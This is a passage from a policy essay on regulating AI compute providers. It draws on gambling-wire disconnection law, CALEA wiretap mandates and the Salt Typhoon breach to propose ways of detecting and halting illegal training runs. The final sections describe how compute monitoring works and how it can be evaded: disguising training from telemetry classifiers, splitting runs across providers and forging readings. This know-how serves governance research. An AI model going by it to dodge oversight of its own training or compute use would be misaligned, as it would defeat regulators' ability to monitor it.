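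A nondiscrimination rule would let a cloud company keep its other businesses but make it treat them like any other customer. The company would have to serve anyone who asks, at uniform, public prices. Narechania and Sitaraman think this is harder to enforce than separating the cloud company from its other businesses, because a regulator must monitor how the company treats each customer or wait for complaints from businesses that are afraid to accuse their own supplier. But separation alone would not be enough, since a cloud company with no other business could still turn customers away or charge them prohibitive prices. They therefore see the two rules as complements.

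Microsoft has since given a clear example of what worries them. In January 2026 Hood explained how the company divides its scarce GPUs. Its own Copilot products come first, then its research and development, and "the remainder" goes to Azure's customers. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Nadella defended the policy by saying that a Copilot customer is as important to Microsoft as an Azure customer.

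Suppose a startup rents GPUs from Azure to run a coding assistant that competes with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. When capacity is short, Microsoft gives Copilot chips first, even if it has no wish to hurt the startup. A nondiscrimination rule would make Microsoft allocate chips to Copilot and the startup on the same terms, while a separation rule would force it to give up one of the two businesses. Microsoft also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strict copy of the Hepburn Act would bar it from running their models too.

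AI companies may have to depend on competitors for compute. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold annual rate in early 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The resulting compute shortage helps explain why Anthropic turned to SpaceX.

Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that common ownership may have benefits, for example when a company designs chips and data centers to work together. They are unsure whether integration or competition would serve customers better, and note that companies can use technical arguments to defend an arrangement that is merely profitable. They would leave the question to an expert regulator with the power to demand information.

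The European Union is closer to acting than the United States. On June 25, 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that AWS and Azure are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms. Neither meets the law's numerical thresholds, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported. The Commission relied instead on their entrenched position, the cost of switching, and the importance of their AI tools to business customers, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. If the Commission confirms the finding, the companies will have six months to comply.

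Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* says gatekeeper designation would let the European Commission require the two companies to sell services separately and make those services work with competitors' services. Such rules would make it easier for customers to leave a provider but would not require the provider to accept anyone.

### Objections to a duty to serve

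One objection to a duty to serve is that customers can go elsewhere. Three large companies and many smaller ones sell cloud computing, and Unit 8200 reportedly had a new provider in mind before Microsoft acted. The Parler and Nayara cases show that moving can be much harder, especially at a day's notice or after a customer has spent years building its operations around one supplier's software. Notice periods and a right to retrieve one's data would prevent much of the harm of being cut off, without forcing a provider to keep a customer permanently.

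Competition is also less useful when all providers are short of chips. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said that customer demand still exceeded its available capacity. A customer refused by one provider may find no capacity to rent from the others.

A duty to serve would not create more chips. If ten companies each want all of a data center, at least nine will get less than they want, and lawmakers would have to define a fair way to divide it. Serving customers in order favors those that signed long contracts early. Selling to the highest bidder favors the richest AI companies, and giving everyone an equal share could leave no one with enough to train a large model. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip makers might have to serve customers equally until supply improves, but "equally" could mean any of these methods. A ban on providers favoring their own products is easier to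 define, because providers could choose any method as long as they applied it to their own products too.

The most serious objection to a duty to serve concerns safety. Such a duty would probably have made it harder for Microsoft to cut off Unit 8200, because Microsoft relied on its own terms, and a state's surveillance may be legal under that state's law. Similarly, if a provider believed that a customer was training a dangerous AI model but no law prohibited the training, the provider would have to keep the machines running until the government intervened.

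Lawmakers could add a safety exception to the duty to serve, but one as broad as AWS's "otherwise objectionable" would leave little of the duty, while one limited to illegal uses would not cover dangers that legislators had not foreseen. They could instead let a provider suspend service immediately, as long as it gave its reasons and defended them before a regulator within days. Parler got a ruling ten days after it sued, but the ruling covered only a request for temporary relief and dealt mostly with what Parler's contract allowed. The regulator, by contrast, could decide whether the provider's reason was good enough.

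## Cutting off gambling lines on official notice

Since 1961, federal law has required phone companies to disconnect customers whom the police accuse of using their lines for illegal gambling. The company warns the customer and cuts the line without judging the accusation, and it owes no damages. A customer who objects has to go to court. Lawmakers could write a similar procedure for compute customers accused of illegally training an AI model.

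### Carriers and the racing wires

Illegal bookmakers in the 1930s and 1940s needed race results before their customers heard them elsewhere. A news service sent them odds, late withdrawals and winners over leased telegraph wires within about a minute and a half, as Bachelder describes in *The Suppression of Bookie Gambling* (1949). By 1937 Moe Annenberg owned the whole national service, and his company was AT&T's fifth-largest customer.

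Few courts considered supplying racing news a crime, even if bookmakers used it, so prosecutors targeted the companies that transmitted it instead. The US Attorney in Chicago warned telephone and telegraph companies that he would hold them to account for aiding illegal gambling if they kept serving Annenberg. They agreed to cut him off, though Bachelder reports an allegation that AT&T then leased the same wires to Annenberg's associates under their own names.

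A former Annenberg manager in Youngstown, Ohio, sued Western Union to keep his wires. Some of his news went lawfully to newspapers, but investigators also traced it to eight or ten gambling places. In *Hamilton v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1940), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio let the company disconnect him, reasoning that an "honest doubt" about the legality of his business was enough.

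Other courts required more than official notice. AT&T and Western Union had added a clause to their published terms that let them refuse service whenever the police reported illegal use. One federal court upheld such a clause in 1948, but another held a year later that a phone company had to weigh the evidence itself and that it "acts at its peril". The Alabama case over May Pike's telephone began when Eugene "Bull" Connor, Birmingham's commissioner of public safety, sent Southern Bell a letter ordering it to remove a list of phones "used for illegal purposes". In *Pike v. Southern Bell Telephone and Telegraph Co* (1955), the Supreme Court of Alabama held that Connor had no power to order this and that his letter was no defense for the company.

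Carriers therefore risked prosecution if they kept serving a bookmaker, and risked having to pay damages if they disconnected an innocent customer because the police asked.

### How section 1084(d) works

The first draft of the Wire Act would have punished carriers for knowingly leasing lines to gamblers. Congress limited the final act's penalties to people in the betting business and replaced the carrier penalty with section 1084(d) of Title 18, which was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026.

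Any federal, state or local law enforcement agency, acting within its jurisdiction, may start the procedure by notifying a carrier in writing that a customer is using or will use a line to send or receive gambling information illegally across state lines. No judge has to approve the notice. On April 25, 1962, the Justice Department sent one to Illinois Bell about a Chicago company that played recorded racing news to anyone who called. The case that followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1963), is the main decision on the statute.

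The carrier must then give the customer "reasonable notice". The Justice Department suggested five days. Illinois Bell allowed eight, in a letter that mentioned the statute but not what the customer had supposedly done. When the notice period ends, the carrier must disconnect the line, and nobody can recover damages from it for complying.

The law protects customers by letting them ask a court or other tribunal to keep the line on or restore it. The Chicago company sued one day before the deadline, and a judge ordered Illinois Bell to leave the phones connected until he had decided the case. A customer only has to claim a right to service and show that the carrier is threatening to cut the line. The carrier then has to prove, in practice with the government's help, that illegal use is more likely than not.

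The government met that standard in Chicago with testimony from a professional gambler who had called the number. It had accused the company of breaking federal law but proved only a violation of Illinois law, which was enough.

A customer who does not sue in time may have no remedy. A racing news business in Delaware kept its phones for seven years after the state's first notice, while it fought the cut-off before a state commission and in the courts. After the business lost every challenge, the phone company gave it nine days' warning and disconnected it in November 1966. The business then sued for damages. In *Tollin v. Diamond State Telephone Co* (1968), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware held that the phone company was immune, even though the state's last notice had not mentioned section 1084(d) or gambling.

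### Fairness to customers

The Chicago company argued that the government was punishing it for a crime without a criminal trial. The Illinois federal court disagreed. It reasoned that Congress wanted to stop bookmakers from getting fast information, not to punish the people who supplied it. The judges also thought a customer who acted promptly would nearly always get a hearing before losing service. They considered it reasonable to leave investigation to the police, since phone companies were worse than the police at detecting illegal use, and to protect the companies from lawsuits in return. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment without giving reasons in *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1964).

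Judge Hubert Will agreed with the result but called the case "exceedingly troublesome". A criminal court could have fined the company at most $500 for a first offense, and only after proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But its phones could be cut off on weaker proof and without a jury, which would put it out of business. Will also warned that Congress could use the same technique to enforce tax, securities or antitrust law, and apply it to other utilities.

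The right to sue protects some people. In *DiGiacomo v. Diamond State Telephone Company* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware sided with a couple whose phone line the government wanted cut. The government's latest evidence of gambling dated from nine months before its notice, and nothing suggested that the gambling would resume. The couple owned the building but were not the phone company's customers, and the judge let them sue because the cut-off would affect them. He also noted that they could not recover money from anyone if they lost the line, because the statute gave the carrier immunity and the government had sovereign immunity, which bars people from suing the government without its consent.

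California had a harsher rule: a phone company had to disconnect a customer at once if the police asked. Edgar Sokol sold racing predictions by telephone, which was legal. San Francisco's police chief wrote to the phone company on October 11, 1961, and two days later Sokol had no phone service. He got it back after two weeks, and the state utilities commission found too little evidence against him. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the California Supreme Court struck down the rule, observing that even a short loss of service could ruin a lawful business. It held that the police must first persuade an impartial tribunal that they have probable cause, much as they would for a search warrant, and that the customer must get a prompt hearing afterward. But it refused to hold the phone company liable for obeying the old rule.

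The same court returned to the subject in *Goldin v. Public Utilities Commission* (1979), after a phone company cut off 39 numbers that police had linked to prostitution. The court accepted that advance warning would let an illegal business change its number and tell its customers. But it thought that planning bombings by phone justified faster action than planning a petty theft. A magistrate could therefore approve a cut-off before a hearing only after finding probable cause to believe that waiting would create a significant danger to the public.

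Federal law gives the customer time to sue before the cut-off but requires no judge to approve the notice. California requires a judge's approval first but allows an immediate cut-off in dangerous cases.

### Minnesota's attempt to block websites

In April 2009, Minnesota tried to apply section 1084(d) to the internet. It told 11 telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon Wireless, to stop computers in the state from reaching nearly 200 gambling sites. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Minnesota Notifies Telecoms to Prohibit Access Between Residents and Gambling Sites* (2009) described this as probably the first time a state had used the law this way. The department planned to expand the list to thousands of sites if the companies cooperated, and to report any refusals to the FCC.

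John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the law did not apply because internet providers were not common carriers and because they had no direct dealings with the gambling sites, which were based overseas (Svensson, *Novel effort in Minnesota seeks ISP gambling block*, 2009). The second objection matters even if a court rejects the first. Illinois Bell could disconnect a racing news company because that company was its customer, but Comcast's customers were the households. Minnesota wanted Comcast to block the gambling sites without disconnecting the households.

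A gambling trade group sued in early May. On June 8 the state withdrew its notices and the group agreed to drop its case, according to MPR News' *Minnesota drops effort to block online gambling* (2009). No court ruled on whether the law covered internet providers. The state official in charge wrote that it might be better to develop clear government policies on internet gambling.

A compute provider deals directly with the customer who rents its machines, so Morris's second objection would not apply. The first objection would still apply because cloud companies are not common carriers under the Communications Act, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

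### The same steps for a training run

A direct copy of section 1084(d) would work like this:

1. A law enforcement agency notifies a compute provider in writing that a customer is using, or will use, its machines to train a model illegally.
2. The provider gives the customer reasonable notice.
3. The provider stops the training and refuses to restart it.
4. The provider owes no damages for complying.
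5. The customer may ask a court to prevent or reverse the stop, and the provider or the agency must prove the illegal use.

Section 1084(d) only helps enforce existing gambling laws. The compute version would likewise need another law that made the training illegal, such as one requiring a license for the largest training runs. Without such a law, an agency that merely thought a model dangerous would have no grounds for a notice.

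Letting any police department send notices would be a mistake. An officer can investigate a bookmaker by calling the number and trying to place a bet, but an illegal training run may look like a legal one from outside. The difference could be the amount of computing, the source of the data or a missing license. A local official could also interrupt work that serves people nationwide, on grounds as weak as Connor's. Giving the power to one federal agency with technical staff would be safer. The Commerce Department is a plausible choice because it already administers export controls on AI chips.

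The agency would still need information from the provider, which knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long. So the Illinois court's view that carriers are worse investigators than the police applies only partly to compute. But a provider may compete with its customer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, and should not decide whether a rival's training is illegal. The provider could report the facts and leave that decision to the agency.

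"Reasonable notice" is harder to define for AI training than for gambling. A bookmaker who keeps his phone for nine more days can take bets during that time, but cutting him off still prevents all later ones. If the agency discovers an illegal eight-week training run in its last week, nine days' notice would let the customer finish the model and copy it to other machines, and cutting off the customer would then achieve little. The same notice would do much less harm if the agency discovered the run in its first week.

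A lawsuit would make this worse, because judges often keep things as they are until they have heard both sides. For the Chicago company, that meant leaving the phones on. Leaving an AI customer's machines on for a few weeks could let the customer finish training the model before the judge rules. Pausing the training would better preserve both sides' positions, because developers save copies of a model at intervals and can usually resume from the last one, losing mostly time.

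California's approach fits this problem better than the federal one. If the agency showed probable cause that finishing a customer's model would create a significant danger, a judge could order an immediate pause and hold a hearing within days. A customer accused of something less urgent, such as filing a report late, would get ordinary notice and could keep training while it argued its case. A pause order would also have to cover other providers, since a customer with a saved copy of its model could continue training elsewhere. *Goldin* is a precedent for this, because the utilities commission eventually told two phone companies to refuse the subscriber new business service anywhere in California.

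A wrongful pause could be very expensive. Sokol was without his phones for two weeks. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, losing the machines for that long would waste about $580 million in rent, and the customer might also fall behind its competitors. If the same machines were running finished models, stopping them all would cut off the public too, so the order should apply only to the training. To comply, the provider would need the technical ability to stop one workload and leave the others running.

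Under a law copied from section 1084(d), the customer would bear this loss, because both the provider and the government would be immune. The new law would also have to settle whether the customer still owes rent during the pause, since the immunity does not. If the customer owed no rent, the provider would lose income from expensive machines because of an accusation against someone else.

Congress could instead compensate customers for wrongful pauses. The agency would then have a reason to check its evidence, and judges would have less reason to block a pause just because the customer could never recover its losses. But an agency that might owe hundreds of millions of dollars could hesitate when the danger was real. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting compensation to the rent and paying it from a separate fund, though the agency would then have less reason to be careful.

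## CALEA: building wiretap capability into the network

CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, requires carriers to install wiretapping equipment in advance. A phone company can disconnect a gambler's line with equipment it already has, but tapping a line on a digital network takes equipment designed for the purpose.

Police still need a court order or other legal authority for a wiretap, since the act does not authorize any. The FCC (1999) explained that the act also aims to protect privacy and to avoid holding back new communications services.

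### The four capabilities

Suppose a judge lets the police listen to a suspected drug dealer's calls. Section 103 of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires the dealer's carrier to have equipment that can do four things:

1. Isolate the dealer's calls and let the government intercept them, without picking up anyone else's. The government can listen as the calls happen, or later if it agrees to wait.
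2. Isolate "call-identifying information", such as the numbers the dealer calls and the numbers that call him. The carrier only has to supply what is reasonably available to it.
3. Deliver the calls and the identifying information in a format that the government can send to its own offices, so that agents do not have to sit in the carrier's building.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, with as little interference with service as possible, while protecting the privacy of other people's communications and the secrecy of the wiretap itself.

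When police have authority to collect only the numbers and not the conversations, the carrier may not include information that reveals where the dealer is, beyond what his phone number shows. If the dealer's mobile phone moves to another company's network and his own carrier loses access to his calls, his carrier must tell the government which company now has that access.

The Attorney General also publishes estimates of how many wiretaps carriers may have to run at once. A carrier that reports it cannot handle its share counts as compliant until the Attorney General agrees to pay for the extra capacity.

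### What the government cannot demand

Under CALEA, the police cannot require a carrier to use a particular network design, or stop it from adopting a new service because the service would be hard to tap. The carrier must still find some way to meet section 103.

Industry engineers can work out the technical details of compliance. Under the safe harbor in section 107, a carrier that follows a published standard from an industry association or standards body counts as compliant with section 103. If no standard exists, a carrier may still launch a service, but it must find its own way to comply. Anyone who considers a standard inadequate, including the police, can ask the FCC to write a better one. The FCC must then choose cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of people who are not under surveillance, and limit the cost to residential customers.

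The safe harbor gives carriers certainty, but if a standard includes few security requirements, a carrier could follow it exactly and still have an intercept system that is easy to hack.

A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If the dealer uses a messaging app with its own encryption, his carrier meets its duty by handing over the scrambled data. The same is true if the carrier sells him the encryption but only he holds the key. The U.S. Code still contained this limit in 2026.

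Section 103 also exempts information services, which in CALEA include file storage, electronic publishing and electronic messaging. A phone company that sells online storage must therefore be able to tap its customers' calls but does not have to design the storage for surveillance. Private networks and equipment that only connects carriers to one another are exempt too.

### Who turns on a wiretap

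Section 105 keeps the police from turning on wiretaps by themselves. A carrier must ensure that any interception "within its switching premises", where it routes calls, can start only with legal authority and the active involvement of one of its officers or employees. If an agent asks for a wiretap without a court order, someone outside the government has a chance to notice and refuse.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the accompanying rules in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026). The FCC must require carriers to supervise the employees involved, prevent unauthorized interceptions, keep secure records, and submit their policies for review.

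Until 2024, section 105 seemed to be mainly about misuse by police and carriers' own staff. A dispute later arose over whether its wording also requires carriers to keep out foreign hackers.

### Who pays, and what happens to carriers that refuse

Congress authorized $500 million for fiscal years 1995 through 1998. According to the Justice Department, the money was for modifying equipment that carriers had installed before January 1, 1995. Any of this equipment that the government did not pay to modify counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it.

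Carriers generally pay for newer equipment themselves. A carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable", and the FCC must consider factors such as public safety, telephone rates, privacy, competition and the carrier's finances. If the FCC agrees, the Attorney General can either pay the additional cost or let the equipment count as compliant.

In 2006 the FCC refused to spread these costs through a national surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it let carriers hire "trusted third parties" to help them comply, which may suit a small company that rarely receives a wiretap order.

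A court can order a carrier to comply with CALEA only if it finds that the police have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities, and that compliance is reasonably achievable, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the court may then impose a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, taking into account the carrier's good faith and ability to pay.

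That penalty is small for a national phone company. It comes to at most $3.65 million a year and covers only days after the court's order, so a carrier pays nothing for earlier violations. In 2006, the FCC gave itself another means of enforcement by copying section 103's requirements into its own rules. CALEA lets the FCC treat violations of those rules like violations of its other telephone rules.

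### Extension to broadband and internet telephony

By 2005 many people were making calls over the internet, which a law limited to traditional phone companies would not have covered. But CALEA's definition of a telecommunications carrier already included any company whose transmission or switching service the FCC found to be "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if covering the company was in the public interest.

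The FCC used this provision in 2005 to extend CALEA to broadband providers that have their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. It reasoned that CALEA defines a carrier more broadly than the Communications Act does. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2006 in *American Council on Education v. FCC*.

As a result, a broadband provider must build in wiretap capability, as a phone company must, even though the Sixth Circuit has since held that broadband is an information service, without a common carrier's duty to serve. These positions are hard to reconcile because CALEA exempts information services and defines them with the same phrase, "offering of a capability", that the Sixth Circuit read broadly in 2025. A broadband provider could now argue that CALEA exempts it. The best answer is that Congress meant CALEA's replacement provision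 to have an effect, and it would have little if every service that replaced the telephone were exempt.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 hackers got into some of the systems that carriers maintain for CALEA. US officials blame Salt Typhoon, a group sponsored by the Chinese government. The officials had been investigating since late spring or early summer when the press reported the intrusions in September.

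On November 13, 2024, the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies also confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

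Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported on a December briefing at which a senior FBI official said the hackers had reached the CALEA systems, but that these were only one of several targets. The CALEA systems were also not always the way in, as investigators found that at two of the companies the hackers had explored other parts of the network first.

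Intercept systems are valuable to a foreign government because they can show whom the United States is watching. If a spy service learns that the FBI is tapping one of the service's agents, it can warn the agent or feed the FBI false information over the tapped line. The FBI official said that CALEA systems handle some national security wiretaps, including those on suspected foreign agents, but declined to say which intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had accessed.

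Tucker (2024) reported for the Associated Press on December 27 that the White House had confirmed that a ninth US telecommunications company had been hacked. Nextgov/FCW put the total at about 80 providers in the United States and abroad. The hackers also accessed the personal communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

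The FCC later acknowledged that the hackers had relied on publicly known software flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". Many of the breached systems did not keep proper logs, which makes an intruder harder to trace. In guidance issued that December, officials told carriers to keep such logs, list their devices and change default passwords, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

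T-Mobile fared better than most. Its security chief and three colleagues spent months looking for suspicious activity, then cut the cable to a compromised system in Bellevue, Washington. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reported that early detection had largely spared the company a widespread breach.

### The dispute over section 105

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that section 105 already required carriers to secure their networks. The section allows interception "only" with legal authority, so the FCC reasoned that carriers had to prevent all other interception, whether by police or hackers. It said a carrier would probably fall short unless it took basic steps such as changing default passwords, limiting employees' access and requiring more than a password to log in. It said that failing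 to fix known software flaws would also appear to break the law.

These steps had to cover the whole company. The FCC explained that protecting the switches alone would not be enough, because an intruder can start on an office computer or a customer website and work toward the switches. It also proposed rules that would have required security plans from a wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies.

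Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted two to one to do so. Its order, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), also withdrew the proposed rules.

The majority, Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty, gave three legal reasons. First, CALEA lets the FCC write and enforce rules but leaves enforcement of the statute itself to the courts, so the FCC could not create a duty just by interpreting section 105. Second, section 105 covers interception within a carrier's switching premises, not its entire network. Third, most courts take "interception" to mean capturing communications as they happen, whereas passwords and access limits also protect stored data.

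They also thought the ruling was bad policy because it applied the same vague standard to every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first. Carr said officials had warned him that it would discourage companies from cooperating with the government. The majority preferred voluntary measures and pointed out that carriers had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats.

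Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She read section 105's requirement that carriers "ensure" lawful interception as a duty to secure their networks, and argued that voluntary promises would give the FCC no standard to enforce after the next breach. She said that if the ruling lacked clarity or public comment, the FCC should have fixed it through a normal rulemaking, which she had proposed and the majority had declined.

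The majority's reading of the statute is better for much of what the hackers took, because downloading a month of call records from a billing database does not start an interception at a switch. But if a hacker turns on a wiretap inside the switch, the carrier has violated section 105 even on the narrow reading. Section 103 also requires carriers to protect information about the government's wiretaps, which is close to what the FBI and CISA said the hackers had copied, but the January ruling relied on section 105 instead.

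The policy argument is weaker. The majority said the ruling did not address the nature of the threat, yet in the same order it described hackers exploiting known flaws, which the ruling required carriers to fix. Much of the evidence that voluntary cooperation was working came from the carriers' trade associations. The objection that the FCC needed a formal rule is a reason to write one, as Gomez wanted, rather than to drop the proposal.

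### The GAO decision and Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell asked GAO whether the FCC should have sent the rescission to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress can use special procedures to reject it. The FCC had not submitted the rescission, and argued that it was an order in an individual proceeding, like a court's decision in a case, and merely restored the earlier state of the law.

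GAO disagreed on July 29, 2026. An order settles the rights of particular parties on particular facts, but the rescission changed every carrier's obligations under CALEA and announced how the FCC would apply the act in the future. GAO therefore considered the rescission a rule that should have gone to Congress first.

The decision casts doubt on whether the rescission ever took effect, but it does not clearly revive the January ruling. GAO cannot cancel an FCC order. GAO also thought the January ruling had the characteristics of a rule, so that ruling might have needed to go to Congress too, but GAO did not decide that question. In any case, the FCC's current majority is unlikely to enforce a duty it considers unlawful.

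In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a voluntary framework of best practices and independent certification for carriers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and then kept from the public for four years. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published it at once, Congress could have imposed mandatory standards in time to prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions. It is hard to know whether he is right, because Congress has still not passed such standards two years after learning of the intrusions.

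### Was mandated access to blame?

Critics of CALEA have long argued that others will eventually exploit wiretap access built for the police. After the intrusions, the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) that it was "widely believed" that CALEA's requirements had made the attack possible.

The FBI's account does not fully support that claim. At two companies, the hackers were already inside the network when they reached the CALEA system, so they must have entered some other way and could have broken in without CALEA.

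A more modest claim is that CALEA made the break-ins more damaging. This is least convincing for the call records, which carriers keep for billing and other purposes of their own. The claim is stronger for the wiretap information. Carriers had to help with wiretaps long before CALEA, so they would have known who some of the targets were anyway. But a hacker in China can read a court order stored on a networked computer system, unlike a paper one in a locked cabinet.

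CALEA's role is hardest to judge for the private communications. If the hackers used the intercept systems to listen to calls, CALEA gave them a tool for spying on Americans. But the FBI and CISA listed the compromised communications separately from the copied wiretap information and did not say how the hackers obtained them.

Those who blame poor security also have good evidence. The hackers exploited known flaws, and T-Mobile largely kept them out even though it had to obey the same wiretap law as its competitors. If the other carriers had fixed those flaws and watched their networks as closely as T-Mobile did, the damage would probably have been much smaller.

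But good security may not be enough against a determined government. The carriers' trade associations told the FCC that groups like Salt Typhoon have "unlimited resources" and that private companies cannot defend themselves alone. They were arguing for cooperation instead of regulation, but their claim also supports CALEA's critics. If carriers cannot reliably keep such hackers out, they will sometimes reach the surveillance tools that the law makes carriers build.

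Poor security therefore better explains how the hackers got in, but CALEA probably increased what they could take. A company can normally limit its losses from a break-in by getting rid of data or tools it does not need. But a carrier that considers its intercept system too dangerous to keep cannot remove it unless it first persuades the FCC that compliance is not reasonably achievable, and the security of other customers' communications is only one of the factors the FCC must weigh.

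## What a CALEA for compute would require

CALEA exempts information services, so it does not cover cloud computing. Congress would have to pass a new law to give compute providers similar duties. Police tap a phone mainly to hear what a suspect says, whereas an AI regulator would usually want to know who is training a large model, how much computing power the training uses, and how to stop it if it is illegal.

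A law modeled on CALEA could adapt its requirements as follows:

| CALEA requires a carrier to be able to | A compute provider would have to be able to | What the provider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one subscriber's calls | Find the account and machines behind a workload | Billing records |
| Supply call-identifying information, such as numbers dialed | Measure the computing power used and tell training from inference | Billing records and hardware readings |
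| Intercept the calls themselves | Read the customer's code, data or model | Access to the customer's files |
| Deliver the results in a usable format | Preserve records and hand them over in a standard format | Secure storage |
| Protect other people's privacy and keep the wiretap secret | Leave out other customers' data and keep the inquiry secret | Limits on employees' access |
| (No equivalent) | Halt a workload on a lawful order | Control of the machines |

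The duty to halt a workload resembles the gambling law's duty to disconnect a line.

Heim and colleagues think providers could help regulators in four roles. As securers, they would protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would keep information about who used which machines. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they have reported. As enforcers, they would restrict customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues based their judgments about feasibility on published research, providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers.

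### Finding the account and measuring its compute

A provider already knows which account is renting which machines, because it bills for them. Customers can lie about their names and addresses, but Heim and colleagues think it is very hard or impossible for them to falsify how many chips they rented and for how long. The largest training runs usually have machines to themselves, which makes one customer's activity easier to isolate than on a shared server.

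However, the account holder may not be the company training the model. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may not know who is using the machines. A landlord such as TeraWulf knows even less, because its tenant owns the computers.

Heim and colleagues call the next step compute accounting. In the simplest version, the provider estimates a customer's total operations by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the rental time and the share of that speed the customer probably achieved. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% of top speed. Even at full speed they could not reach 10²⁶, a threshold that US rules and bills have used for the largest training runs, so the provider could rule out such a run using only the bill.

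For the biggest customers, the bill shows only that a large run is possible. At the same speed and 40% use, the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, but the customer might be using them for many small experiments or to answer users' questions. Power use, network traffic and counters inside the chips could provide more exact measurements. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect much of this information to maintain their machines.

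A customer could also divide a training run among several providers, each of which would see only its own share. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult if the threshold were just above the size of today's largest runs. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so the customer would have to find more than ten large providers. But this argument applies only to runs far above the threshold. A customer could split a run twice the size of the threshold among three providers and keep each share below it, so a regulator would need some way to combine the providers' records.

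### Telling training from inference

When a finished model answers a question, a process called inference, the computer passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to improve the model, and an update that changes it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

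In 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that software could distinguish types of AI workload with about 95% accuracy. They warned that the researchers had mostly created the workloads themselves and tested few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

More recent results are better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that identified training with 98.2% accuracy without seeing any code or data. It used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second from 162 workloads on nine types of chip. The software mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, so a provider that checked 10,000 non-training workloads would wrongly flag about 300. Checking only customers with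 enough chips for a very large run would avoid most of those errors.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work. When the type of disguise was new to their software, it classified about 92% of cases correctly on average. It did worst, at 43–87%, when the people hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the software. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, because the chips have to exchange data in recognizable ways. That is encouraging for detecting large runs, which can use hundreds of thousands of chips, but the biggest test used only eight.

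These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer ordinarily controls its own programs but not the software underneath, so the provider can usually trust what it measures. The provider has less reason to trust its measurements when it rents out bare machines and the customer installs all the software. An AI company that owns its machines could forge the readings it sends to a regulator.

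An outside sensor would make forgery harder. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and made five-second recordings. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. They tested only one chip. An inspector would also need physical access to the machines and probably a constant presence on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines other possible checks, including tapping network cables and rerunning part of a workload. Such measures make more sense for AI companies that supply their own compute than for ordinary cloud customers.

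The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may grow too similar to tell apart reliably. For example, a model that learns by trial and error generates many answers between updates, so much of its training consists of inference. A duty based on a customer's total compute would avoid this problem, but it would also cover companies that only run finished models.

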